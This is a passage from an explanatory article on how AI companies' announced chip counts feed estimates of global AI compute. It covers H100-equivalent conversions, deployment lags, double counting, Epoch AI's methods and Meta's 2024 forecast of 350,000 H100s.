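# Chip Counts Announced by AI Companies as Evidence for Global Compute Estimates

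## What companies announce when they announce a chip count

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for the arithmetic that training and running AI models requires. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Companies that buy or use these chips in bulk often publicly state how many they have, have ordered or plan to deploy. Researchers collect these counts to learn how much AI computing power the world has, who controls it and how fast it is growing.

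Chip sellers report their sales mostly in dollars. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, consists of estimates because chip companies "do not consistently disclose exact sales". Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its data center revenue every quarter. In mid-2024 it also reported what share of revenue came from its biggest customers, but it didn't name them, and some may have been resellers. Converting revenue into a number of chips requires knowing the price. In a 2024 estimate, Epoch AI used a range of $20,000 to $40,000 for an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time. At those prices, a billion dollars of sales could mean anywhere from 25,000 to 50,000 chips.

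Nvidia has occasionally given total shipments. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed shipments outside China equal to about 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of its successor, Blackwell. Those totals don't show who got the chips, so a buyer's own number is one of the few direct statements of a single company's chip count.

To use an announced chip count, a reader needs to know what stage the chips have reached, what date the count refers to, what unit it is in, whether it is a stock or a flow, and whether the company owns the chips or rents them. Many announcements don't specify at least one of these.

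### Stage and date

A chip passes through four stages from purchase to use. It is *ordered* once the buyer has signed a contract, and *delivered* once the seller has handed over the hardware. It is *installed* once technicians have put it in a rack and connected it to power, cooling and a network. It is *operational* once it is running workloads in the data center.

An announced count can refer to any of these stages, and the number of chips differs widely between them. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) sorts publicly known clusters of Nvidia chips into deployed, installing and announced. For the GB200 and GB300, the main Blackwell products, it counted 100,128 GPUs deployed on July 1, 2026, another 308,640 installing and 1.66 million announced. Adding up all the public numbers would have given about twenty times the deployed figure.

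The index must miss most of the working chips, because it shows only 100,000 running, while Nvidia had shipped about 3 million Blackwell GPUs by the previous October. This is probably because companies publicize future projects much more readily than they report counts for finished ones. Public counts therefore tend to come early, and they are also a skewed sample of the chips that exist.

Even a chip counted as "delivered" may not be running yet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a companion database, notes that Nvidia and other vendors book revenue when hardware reaches their immediate customer, which can be a server assembler rather than the company that will run the chips. Assembly and onward delivery take time, and installation can then take weeks or months more. CoreWeave, a neocloud (a newer company whose main business is renting out AI chips), put its installation time at about three months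 in May 2025 and at "within weeks" by late that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The deployment lag is the whole delay between when the seller books revenue and when the chip is working.

The date of an announcement can also differ from the date to which its number applies. A company that promises a certain number of chips "by the end of the year" is making a forecast, but later writers sometimes repeat such forecasts as if the company already had the chips. Figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports, based on the company's disclosures, that OpenAI's data center capacity was roughly 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. At the end of either 2024 or 2025, a year-old figure for OpenAI would have been too low by a factor of about three.

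### Chips, H100-equivalents and gigawatts

The simplest unit is the chip, but it isn't always clear what counts as one. A GB200 "superchip" combines one ordinary processor with two B200 GPUs, and each GPU contains two separate pieces of silicon (dies), so one superchip could count as one, two or four chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database says that industry sources who write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs. Huang's own figure for Blackwell was 6 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales estimates interprets this as a count of dies and halves it to get the 3 million above.

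Chips also differ greatly in speed, so adding up units from different makers or generations says little about computing power. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a fleet as the number of H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI calculates it like this:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

The 1,979 trillion is the H100's own speed. "8-bit" refers to how precisely the chip stores each number. Chips calculate faster at lower precision, and Epoch AI chose 8-bit formats because it believes the major AI developers now use them widely. "Dense" means that the chip performs every operation. Nvidia's data sheets normally list a "sparse" speed, which is twice as high because it assumes that the chip can skip half of the values. The H100's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion, so its dense speed is half that.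 Using the sparse speed for a new chip and the dense speed for the H100 would wrongly double the new chip's H100e.

A hypothetical AI developer rents four kinds of chips from several cloud companies. In Epoch AI's sales data, a GB200 Blackwell GPU counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e), Amazon's Trainium2 as about 0.67, and Google's older TPU v4 as about 0.14.

| Chip | Invented count | H100e per chip (8-bit) | H100e (8-bit) | H100e per chip (16-bit) | H100e (16-bit) |
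|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| GB200, counted by GPU | 40,000 | 2.5 | 100,000 | 2.5 | 100,000 |
| Trainium2 | 150,000 | 0.67 | 100,500 | 0.67 | 100,500 |
| TPU v4 | 200,000 | 0.14 | 28,000 | 0.28 | 56,000 |
| Total | 490,000 | | 328,500 | | 356,500 |

The developer could honestly announce either 490,000 chips or about 330,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The 40,000 Blackwell GPUs are 8% of the chips but supply 30% of the computing power.

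The last two columns use a 16-bit definition, which Epoch AI used in 2024, with the H100 at 989 trillion operations a second. For most chips the choice makes little difference, since halving the precision roughly doubles the speed of both the chip and the H100. But the TPU v4 peaks at 275 trillion operations a second in either format, so switching to the 16-bit definition, which halves the H100's speed, doubles the TPU v4's H100e. The switch raises this mixed fleet's total by about 9% and would double the total for a fleet of only TPU v4s. Companies that use the term "H100-equivalents" often don't define it. Meta, for example, gave no formula with its 2024 forecast of about 600,000 H100-equivalents.

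H100e measures theoretical speed, however it is defined. Epoch AI cautions that chips also differ in memory, data transfer speed and software stability, and that the conversion works better for training models than for running them. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

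Some companies state power in gigawatts instead of a chip count. Analysts often have to work from these figures because developers "rarely disclose the exact AI chips they have available", according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). A figure may refer to IT power, which is the electricity available to the chips, the servers around them and the network, or to facility power, which also includes cooling and other building loads. Epoch AI converts IT power to facility power by multiplying by 1.2 for the largest operators, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence about the site.

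Whether a gigawatt figure covers only IT power or the whole facility can change a chip count considerably. Nvidia rates a B200 at 1,200 watts. Epoch AI's factors add the GPU's share of the server and other computing equipment, which brings the total to about 2,100 watts of IT power. One gigawatt of IT power is then enough for about 480,000 of these GPUs. If the gigawatt covers the whole facility, and facility power is 1.4 times IT power, the number falls to about 340,000. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* have a total capacity of 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts of facility power. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so a utility's record of electricity used would give a lower figure.

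### Stock, flow and the size of the world total

A stock is what a company holds on a given day, and a flow is what it buys or receives over a period. Journalists and executives use the same phrasing for both ("half a million chips this year"), and the two can be of similar size because fleets are growing so fast. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e. Google's entire stock at the end of 2025, including its Nvidia chips, was only about 5 million H100e. Growth rates also depend on the unit used. Shipments that quarter rose by about 65% in chips but doubled in computing power, because newer and faster TPUs made up more of the total.

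The world stock can be estimated by adding up past sales. Epoch AI does this with estimated sales since 2022 and doesn't subtract retired chips, on the grounds that older chips contribute little compared with recent ones. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (2026) put the total at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, though its Nvidia data ran only to October 2025. By May, Epoch AI put the computing power sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100e. Not all of it was running, and the working stock would have been about 16 million H100e if chips started operating one quarter after sale, or about 12 million if they took two quarters.

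Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. This is a count of units, which is easy to confuse with the H100e total. The two figures are close only because the many chips weaker than an H100 happen to offset the stronger ones.

The stock is certainly larger now. In May, Epoch AI expected computing capacity to grow two- to threefold during 2026, which would bring cumulative sales to between 40 and 60 million H100e by the end of the year. This is an extrapolation from spending plans, so the 20 million figure is firmer. A cluster of 100,000 GB200 GPUs, or 250,000 H100e, is a little over 1% of that world total. Even a very large announcement can therefore change a global estimate only slightly, though it can greatly change the estimate for one company.

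### Owners and users

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, mostly from hyperscalers, the largest data center operators (Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle). Epoch AI estimates that those five owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at that point, and a list of owners would show nearly all of them under other companies' names.

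Adding up announcements can count the same chips twice. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with roughly 300,000 H100e that belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX. Both companies can truthfully include those chips in a statement about their computing power. Sometimes more than two companies can count the same chips, because Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and then rents it out to its own customers. Air Street Press deals with this by assigning each cluster to its owner or operator and leaving tenants out.

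Ownership figures can also overstate how much computing power an AI developer has. Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but about half of what it devotes to machine learning goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, used slightly under half of Google's total. Epoch AI also attributes to technology companies some hardware that belongs partly to outside investors or to the data center's developer, often through a joint venture.

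### Where the number appears

Chip counts reach the public through several channels, and readers can reasonably trust each one roughly in proportion to the consequences the speaker would face for a mistake. The ranking below is a rule of thumb that assumes US law.

Social media posts come last. An executive can publish one without review by a lawyer or accountant, and if the company is private, a missed target may bring little more than embarrassment. Posts can still lead to legal action, however. In 2018 the US securities regulator sued Musk over a post about taking Tesla private, and Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle.

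More people usually review a press release, including any supplier or customer it names. It is also marketing, and partners in a deal often share an interest in announcing the largest number they can defend, so phrases such as "up to" deserve attention.

On an earnings call, executives of a listed company speak to people who trade on what they hear. Shareholders can sue for fraud over a misleading statement, and the same analysts will ask questions again three months later. Securities filings carry the heaviest consequences. The chief executive and the finance chief must personally certify annual and quarterly reports, and investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a material error in the offering documents without proving that anyone intended it.

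How firmly a chip count commits a company depends on whether the chips are planned or already installed, as well as on where the company announces it. US law protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with suitable warnings, so a plan to deploy chips, even in a filing, binds a company much less than a statement that it has installed them.

The strongest sources are often the least specific. Companies must report their revenue and capital spending, but no general rule requires them to report how many chips they have. Analysts therefore still use weaker sources and check them against other evidence where they can. Epoch AI's data center research draws on Musk's posts about xAI's two Colossus sites. It also uses a voluntary impact report from Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for the number of GPUs there.

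## How analysts use announced counts in a global total

Most estimates of the world's stock of AI chips are top-down. An analyst converts the sellers' revenue into a number of chips and then divides those chips among the buyers. A bottom-up estimate instead adds up known clusters or data centers, and announced counts are its main input. Announced counts matter less in top-down estimates, but a single one can still greatly change the figure for one company or one type of chip.

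### From revenue to chips

An estimate that Epoch AI published in October 2024 is simple enough to follow by hand. Nvidia's data center division had taken in $111 billion in the ten quarters to July 2024. Part of that came from networking equipment, which Epoch AI subtracted. It then assumed that every chip sold in 2022 was an A100, the H100's predecessor, at $10,000 to $15,000, and that every later chip was an H100 at $20,000 to $40,000. With values from the middle of its ranges, the calculation goes like this:

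- From 2023 to mid-2024, revenue was $96.4 billion. About 83% of it was for chips, which leaves $80 billion. At about $28,000 per chip, that makes 2.8 million H100s.
- In 2022, revenue was $15 billion. About 76% of it was for chips, which leaves $11.4 billion. At about $12,000 per chip, that makes 930,000 A100s. An A100 has just under a third of an H100's 16-bit speed, so these chips add about 0.3 million H100e.

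The total is about 3.1 million H100e, which Epoch AI reported as roughly 3 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the price per chip. The H100 count would be 4 million at $20,000 and 2 million at $40,000.

Epoch AI's current model repeats this arithmetic for every quarter and every major type of chip. Nvidia doesn't consistently report sales by chip, but its executives often give enough detail on earnings calls to divide the revenue by chip type. In the quarter ending January 2025, for example, Blackwell brought in $11 billion. Epoch AI's price range for a GB200 is $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU, so $11 billion corresponds to roughly 260,000 to 330,000 GPUs. The price is hard to determine partly because Nvidia sells some GPUs alone and others inside complete servers. A reported price for a whole rack includes networking gear and may include parts from other suppliers.

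Estimates of computing power can depend more on which chips a company sold than on how many. In January 2026, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about when Google had moved from one TPU version to the next and about the profit margin in the price. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the estimated number of TPUs rose by about 5%, but their estimated computing power rose by 36%, mainly because newer versions had arrived sooner than Epoch AI had previously assumed.

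Nvidia's own shipment totals provide the best check on the result. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had shipped 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025. Huang's figures were 4 million and 3 million. If his round numbers are exact, the estimate is 300,000 Hoppers too high and 460,000 Blackwells too low, a net shortfall of about 850,000 H100e.

The close match on Hoppers doesn't independently confirm Epoch AI's estimate, because Nvidia's disclosed figure helped to set that estimate. When Epoch AI fixed a coding error that had set some prices too high, the corrected model produced more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed. Epoch AI therefore raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the total almost back to where it had been.

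### From chips to buyers

Nvidia doesn't name its largest customers in its filings, but when it reports earnings, it often states what share of data center revenue comes from the biggest cloud companies. Epoch AI assumes that these shares include chips that reach these companies through server makers. It has also worked out which companies each statement probably covers.

| Quarter ending | Share of data center revenue | Nvidia's category | Companies probably included |
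|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | roughly 45% | cloud service providers | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| January 2025 | about 50% | large cloud service providers | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| April 2025 | just under 50% | large cloud service providers | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| July 2025 | about 50% | large cloud service providers | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| January 2026 | slightly over 50% | hyperscalers | the same four and Meta |

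Nvidia's figure has stayed at about half, but it used to cover four cloud companies and, by the quarter ending January 2026, covered five hyperscalers, including Meta. Meta probably accounts for a little over 10% of Nvidia's data center revenue, so 50% for the four cloud companies means about 60% for all five. The five companies' combined share must therefore have fallen by that quarter.

Epoch AI relies on outside analysts to divide that half among companies. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated how many Nvidia AI chips each hyperscaler bought in 2024: 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle. Omdia's total for all of Nvidia's customers was well below Epoch AI's, perhaps because it covered only part of the year, so Epoch AI used only the proportions. Microsoft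 bought 40% of the five companies' 1.2 million chips. If the five accounted for 45% of Nvidia's revenue, Microsoft accounted for 18%. Epoch AI settled on 19% of total revenue for Microsoft, or 21% of data center revenue.

Two further adjustments follow. The analysts' figures are mostly from 2024, and by 2025 Meta's capital spending was growing so fast that a constant 11% share would have meant a falling proportion of that spending going to Nvidia. Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13%. Hyperscalers also seem to pay 5–10% less per server than smaller cloud companies, so each of their dollars buys more chips. If they make up half the market and *d* is their discount, the correction is:

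chips per dollar, relative to the market average = (1 − 0.5 × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

This gives between 1.03 and 1.06, so the correction adds 3–6% to a hyperscaler's chip count.

Nobody knows these inputs exactly. Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range and uses Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer draws one value at random from each range, calculates the result and repeats this many times. The middle 90% of the results make up the 90% interval. In the 2024 estimate, the share of Nvidia's revenue from its largest buyer ranged from 12% to 25%. Combining the extremes of price and share would give that buyer anywhere from 240,000 to 1 million H100s. If errors in price and share are independent, they will rarely both push the count far in the same direction, so the 90% interval is narrower, at about 300,000 to 820,000. This interval reflects only the uncertainty the analyst has put into the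 model and doesn't allow for a mistaken assumption that nobody has questioned.

### Where an announced count enters

Announced counts matter most when analysts have no revenue figures to work from. Amazon designs its Trainium chips and keeps them, so no outside sales figure exists. Epoch AI had inferred about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips from the size of Amazon's data centers, but cut its estimate to 1.4 million after Amazon published a count.

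Analysts use announced counts of Nvidia chips mainly to check their estimates of a buyer's share. Meta's purchase plan for 2024 implied that it would get about 12.5% of that year's Hoppers, close to the analysts' estimate of 11%. Some announcements allow only a rough check. In October 2022 Nvidia announced that Oracle would add "tens of thousands" of A100 and H100 GPUs. Epoch AI compared this with the more than a million Nvidia GPUs sold in 2023 and inferred that Oracle's share had reached several percent. A count this vague makes a share near zero unlikely, but analysts can't use it to tell 3% from 8%.

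Analysts can also check an estimated share against the known size of a site. Epoch AI's estimated share for Oracle implied purchases of just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. By September, Oracle's largest site, in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 H100e installed. Half of Oracle's new chips could plausibly have gone there, since Oracle has other cloud customers. If the site had held more than Oracle's estimated purchases, the share would have been too low.

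Epoch AI estimates xAI's compute by adding up the working capacity of the company's two Colossus sites, partly from company statements, instead of using a revenue share. It gets about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, which mostly leaves out chips that had arrived but weren't running yet. A table that ranks xAI beside Microsoft or Google therefore compares xAI's operational chips with the others' purchases, which makes xAI look somewhat smaller than it is.

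Analysts can also use a count to interpret other companies' power figures. CoreWeave disclosed its number of GPUs and its power capacity for the same date, and dividing the capacity by the number of GPUs gives the watts per chip in a real fleet. Analysts can use that ratio to convert megawatts into chips when a company reports only its power.

### Scaling up from one buyer

In principle, one good count is enough to estimate the whole world's stock. An anchor is a figure that an analyst treats as comparatively well known and uses to fix the less certain parts of an estimate. If the anchor is a buyer's chip count, then:

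world units = buyer's units ÷ buyer's share of world units

Suppose a company announces that it received 300,000 H100s in a year, and an analyst believes those were 10% of all H100s sold that year. The analyst would then estimate that 3 million were sold worldwide. The table shows how the estimate changes if the count is right but the share is wrong (all numbers are invented).

| Assumed share | True share | Estimated world total | True world total | Error |
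|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 3 million | 3.75 million | 20% too low |
| 10% | 10% | 3 million | 3 million | none |
| 10% | 12% | 3 million | 2.5 million | 20% too high |

The estimated global total is wrong by the same percentage as the buyer's assumed share. An error of two percentage points in the share shifts the total by 10% if the assumed share is 20%, and by 40% if it is 5%. Counts from large buyers are therefore a better basis for the estimate.

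An error in the count also changes the estimate by the same proportion. If the 300,000 chips were orders and the company had received only 240,000, the estimate would be 25% too high even if the share were correct. If the true share were also 12% rather than 10%, the real total would be 2 million and the estimate would be 50% too high. The count and the share must cover the same type of chip, the same period and the same stage, such as ordered or received. Dividing all the chips a company owns by its share of one year's sales, for example, gives a meaningless number.

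A harder problem is where the share comes from. If the analyst got it by dividing the buyer's chips by an existing estimate of the world total, the formula returns that same estimate. If it comes from the seller's revenue, the analyst could have divided that revenue by the price per chip without using the announced count. In that case, the analyst can still use the count to check the price. If total chip revenue was $75 billion, a world total of 3 million chips implies an average price of $25,000, and 2.5 million implies $30,000. An analyst with good evidence about prices can then judge whether the announced count is believable.

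Analysts can apply the same method to a chip seller by dividing its shipments by its market share. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, estimated that Nvidia shipped 1.2 million H100e in 2023, about 60% of the market, for a world total of 2 million. If Nvidia's share had been 75%, the total would have been 1.6 million. The 400,000 difference consists entirely of other companies' chips, mostly Google's TPUs, and Google doesn't disclose how many it has.

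### From chips sold to chips working

All of these totals count chips when the seller books the revenue. To find out how many are running, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) applies a deployment lag. It assumes that the chips running today are the ones that had been sold one lag ago:

operational share = stock one lag ago ÷ stock today

Epoch AI estimates the lag at 0.5 to 2 quarters, with a middle value of about one quarter. The lag matters more when the stock is growing fast, because a larger share of the chips is new.

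| Deployment lag | Operational share if the stock triples each year | Operational share if it doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 quarters | 87% | 92% |
| 1 quarter | 76% | 84% |
| 2 quarters | 58% | 71% |

The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. With growth that fast, a company could truthfully say it had bought a million chips when between 580,000 and 870,000 were in operation.

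Epoch AI estimated that Google owned 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of it in TPUs. It put the operational share at 69%, which left 3.42 million H100e in use, with a 90% interval of 2.62 to 4.55 million. Meta's operational share was higher, at 74%. The range of lags was the same for both companies, but Google's stock had grown faster during the year, by about 3.7-fold compared with about 2.8-fold for Meta.

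Epoch AI warns that assuming a uniform lag can mislead, and that detailed evidence on real lags is lacking. Delays sometimes affect the whole industry at once. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly held up many GB200 installations for months after cloud companies had received the servers, so the share of chips in operation was unusually low for a while. Such delays can't keep growing without eventually reducing sales, because customers will stop buying chips they can't install. Strong sales are therefore some evidence that earlier chips were installed, but only in retrospect.

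Lags also differ from chip to chip, so applying an average lag to every chip can understate the share that are working. Epoch AI gives a hypothetical case in which two-thirds of chips wait in storage for a year and the rest start working almost immediately. If the stock triples each year, 56% of chips would be working, because every chip in the fast group is running, including the many sold recently. Assuming a one-year lag for all chips would give 33%, and even the correct average lag of eight months would give only 48%.

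Applying the lag is also wrong for some announced counts. Amazon described its 1.4 million Trainium2 chips as "landed", which could mean delivered or operational. If they were already operational, subtracting another quarter of growth would count the delay twice.

### Lists of announced clusters

Analysts who add up clusters don't need prices, revenue shares or lags, but they have to find the clusters first. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic public attempt in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They counted a system if its AI chips were on one campus and it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. For each 12-day window from January 2019 to early 2025, they ran Google searches for terms such as "H100 cluster". They used a language model to extract names and chip counts from more than 20,000 websites, then checked the resulting list of about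 2,500 possible systems by hand. They also used existing lists, including the Top500 ranking of supercomputers.

The resulting dataset had 825 entries. Before analyzing it, Pilz and colleagues removed:

- 99 that were too small or fell outside the definition for another reason
- 92 that they thought had more than a 25% chance of being duplicates
- 36 that were not, or not clearly, on a single campus
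- 15 whose existence they rated as less than "likely"
- 113 that were still only planned in March 2025

That left 470. Removing the planned systems reduced the chip count the most. The operational systems contained about 830,000 H100s and H200s, and the planned ones would have added another 920,000 H100s, more than doubling the total.

The remaining entries still required some guesswork. Owners sometimes gave only a minimum, such as "more than 4,000" GPUs, so the team had to choose a number. The team also usually had to treat the date of the first report as the date the system started running.

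Pilz and colleagues estimated that they had found only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They compared their chip counts with outside estimates of production and of company purchases, and the coverage varied greatly:

| Group | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 20–37% |
| AMD MI300X | about 18% |
| Nvidia A100 | about 12% |
| Google TPUs | less than 4% |
| Nvidia chips made for China | about 2% |
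| Meta's H100s | 43% |
| Google's H100s | about 5% |
| Apple's H100s | none |

Analysts give several reasons for the gaps in announced counts. Companies may gain from publicity, but they may also want to hide their plans from competitors. A hyperscaler has some reason to publicize its largest cluster but almost none to describe its smaller ones. Nvidia and AMD advertise customers' clusters to attract more customers, whereas Google uses its TPUs in its own data centers, so it has less reason to advertise them. Chinese companies may want to avoid the attention of US regulators. Searches in English and Chinese also miss announcements in other languages.

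A more recent list has similar gaps. In July 2026, Air Street Press counted 460,904 deployed Hopper GPUs, about 12% of the 4 million that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. xAI's Colossus 1 accounted for 200,000 of them. The list also has far fewer Hoppers than Pilz and colleagues had found more than a year earlier, although Nvidia kept selling them throughout 2025. The two lists use different sources and different criteria for what counts as a cluster, and these differences evidently affect the total more than a year of new construction does.

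Simply adding announcements together creates errors in both directions. Some chips appear more than once, because an owner and a tenant can both count them, or because a cluster can be announced as a plan, then as a first phase and finally as an expanded site. Pilz and colleagues dropped older entries once newer ones had replaced them, but someone adding up press releases would have to notice each overlap.

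Most chips, however, are never announced. Hyperscalers rarely publish complete counts. Their share of the world's AI computing power rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing power belongs to smaller owners, including dozens of neoclouds, for which Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown. Analysts have no reason to expect the double-counted chips to offset the missing ones.

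An analyst also can't fix the problem by dividing a list's total by its coverage. The coverage figure comes from production and sales estimates, so the division would just give back the top-down total. The lists are more useful for tracking the largest sites and how fast they grow.

### From single estimates to linked datasets

The early estimates were snapshots, such as Omdia's 2023 estimate that Nvidia had sold 500,000 H100s in one quarter, including 150,000 each to Microsoft and Meta. PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips and bags $14.5 billion* compared this estimate with Nvidia's data center revenue of $14.5 billion. At $20,000 to $40,000 each, the chips would have brought in $10–20 billion, so the article concluded that the estimate was consistent with that revenue.

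That test was loose, since anything from about 360,000 to 725,000 chips would have passed it. Epoch AI later put the average price of an H100 in 2023 at $27,000 to $35,000, which would make 500,000 of them worth $13.5–17.5 billion. Excluding networking, Nvidia's revenue from all AI chips that quarter was only about $12 billion. Omdia's figure was probably too high, unless it included cheaper chips.

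Epoch AI's October 2024 estimate covered the accumulated stock instead of one quarter's sales, and gave ranges for its inputs. Later that year CharlesD, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, published similar company-by-company estimates. Dean extended the approach in April 2025 and estimated a world total of 4 million H100e at the end of 2023 and 8.5 million a year later. Dean divided the total among owners and then among users, partly using Omdia's figures for spending on AI servers. Dean converted Microsoft's $32 billion of spending in 2024 into 800,000 H100e. Google's $22 billion gave a higher figure, 1 million, because Google's own chips cost it much less.

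Dean forecast 18 million H100e for the end of 2025, close to the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI later estimated. But Epoch AI's figures imply only about 7 million at the end of 2024, so Dean seems to have started from too high an estimate and then expected too little growth.

Dean's figure for Anthropic also shows that counting a planned cluster as finished can make an estimate too high. Dean estimated that the company had 360,000 H100e at the end of 2024, much of it from a cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips that Amazon had supposedly just provided. Epoch AI later estimated that Amazon had received only about 300,000 Trainium2 chips in total by then, and its estimate for Anthropic is 209,000 H100e.

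In 2026 Epoch AI replaced its single estimate with three linked datasets. The first, on sales, came out on January 8, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported. The second, on owners, followed on April 6 with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and the third, on users, came out on September 9. The owners dataset divides the chips in the sales dataset among their owners. For Google and Meta, the users dataset starts from the owners dataset. For other developers, it starts from disclosures about power, spending or individual sites. The world total in the owners dataset covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which Epoch AI considers few by comparison.

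The uncertainty grows at each step. For Google at the end of 2025, the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval is about 1.4 times the bottom for chips owned, 1.7 times after the correction for deployment lag, and 2.5 times for the part that Google DeepMind uses (1.01 to 2.55 million H100e). Sales revenue is a poor guide to how a company divides its chips internally, so the last step depends heavily on a remark by Google's finance chief about the cloud business's share.

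## Meta's forecast of 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024

On January 18, 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote on Instagram that the company was building infrastructure that would include "350k H100s by the end of this year". TechPowerUp's *Meta Will Acquire 350,000 H100 GPUs* (2024) quotes him as putting the total at "almost 600k H100s equivalents of compute if you include other GPUs". Companies rarely give figures for their Nvidia purchases. Epoch AI cites this statement as an exception and uses the number to check its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's sales. The reliability of that check depends on what Zuckerberg meant and on what Meta went on to buy.

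### How the wording changed

Zuckerberg gave the forecast in several slightly different forms. In an Instagram video, he forecast "around" 350,000 H100s and "around" 600,000 H100e, according to APH Networks' *Zuckerberg's Meta Is Spending Billions to Buy 350,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs*. In an interview with The Verge, which OODA Loop excerpts, the figure was "more than 340,000" H100s that Meta would "own".

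News reports made bigger changes to Meta's forecast. Reuters (2024) reported that Meta planned to have 350,000 H100s but described the 600,000 H100 equivalents as 600,000 "total GPUs". SiliconANGLE's *Meta plans to buy 350K Nvidia GPUs to build artificial general intelligence* (2024) reported that Meta planned to "snap up" about 350,000 H100s, which presented the total Meta expected to have at the end of the year as the number it would buy that year.

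Meta repeated the forecast several times. On its February 1 earnings call, Meta (2024) gave both numbers again. In a March post on its engineering blog, Meta said it was "aiming to" reach 350,000 H100s and the equivalent of "nearly 600,000" by the end of the year. In a June engineering post, Meta (2024) described a plan to reach 600,000 GPUs "in the next year". The June post doesn't use the H100-equivalent unit, and its deadline could be mid-2025. The change may reflect a delay or just loose wording.

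Other people later repeated the forecast as fact. Lockwood, whose website covers AI and high-performance computing, recorded in November 2024 that Meta had 350,000 H100s and 600,000 H100e. *AI Infra at Meta* (Bland, 2025), a conference talk given the following August, put Meta's Nvidia chips alone at "over 600K H100 equivalents". Bland works at Meta and may have known the real number, but the slide cites the March 2024 post, which contained only a forecast and covered all of Meta's GPUs, not just Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, Meta never confirmed whether it had met the goal.

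### The other 250,000

The forecast also included 250,000 H100 equivalents from "other GPUs", which Zuckerberg didn't name. The Verge's article, as quoted in Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg's New Goal is Creating AGI*, mentions Nvidia's older A100s and other AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Meta will have 350,000 of Nvidia's fastest AI GPUs* reports that Meta was also buying AMD's MI300.

Older Nvidia chips can't easily fill the gap of 250,000 H100e. The Next Platform, a trade publication, guessed in March 2024 that Meta had about 76,000 A100s and 62,000 V100s, a still older model. Together these equal less than 28,000 H100e. Meta would have needed about 800,000 A100s to fill the whole gap, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that Nvidia sold only about 930,000 to all its customers in 2022.

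AMD chips could account for most of the rest. Epoch AI later estimated that Meta owned 220,000 H100e of AMD chips at the end of 2024. Adding these and The Next Platform's guess to 350,000 H100s gives 598,000, which closely matches "almost 600k". The match may be a coincidence, since Zuckerberg spoke before Meta had bought most of those AMD chips.

The conversion rate Meta used is also unknown. By peak arithmetic speed, AMD's MI300X equals about 1.3 H100s, but a commenter on The Next Platform's article suggested that two MI300s might equal one H100. If Meta had used that ratio, the same AMD chips would have added a little over 80,000 H100 equivalents instead of 220,000.

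It is also unclear when Meta would count a chip. "Own" suggests on delivery, while "compute infrastructure" suggests only once the chip is installed and running.

### Stock or flow

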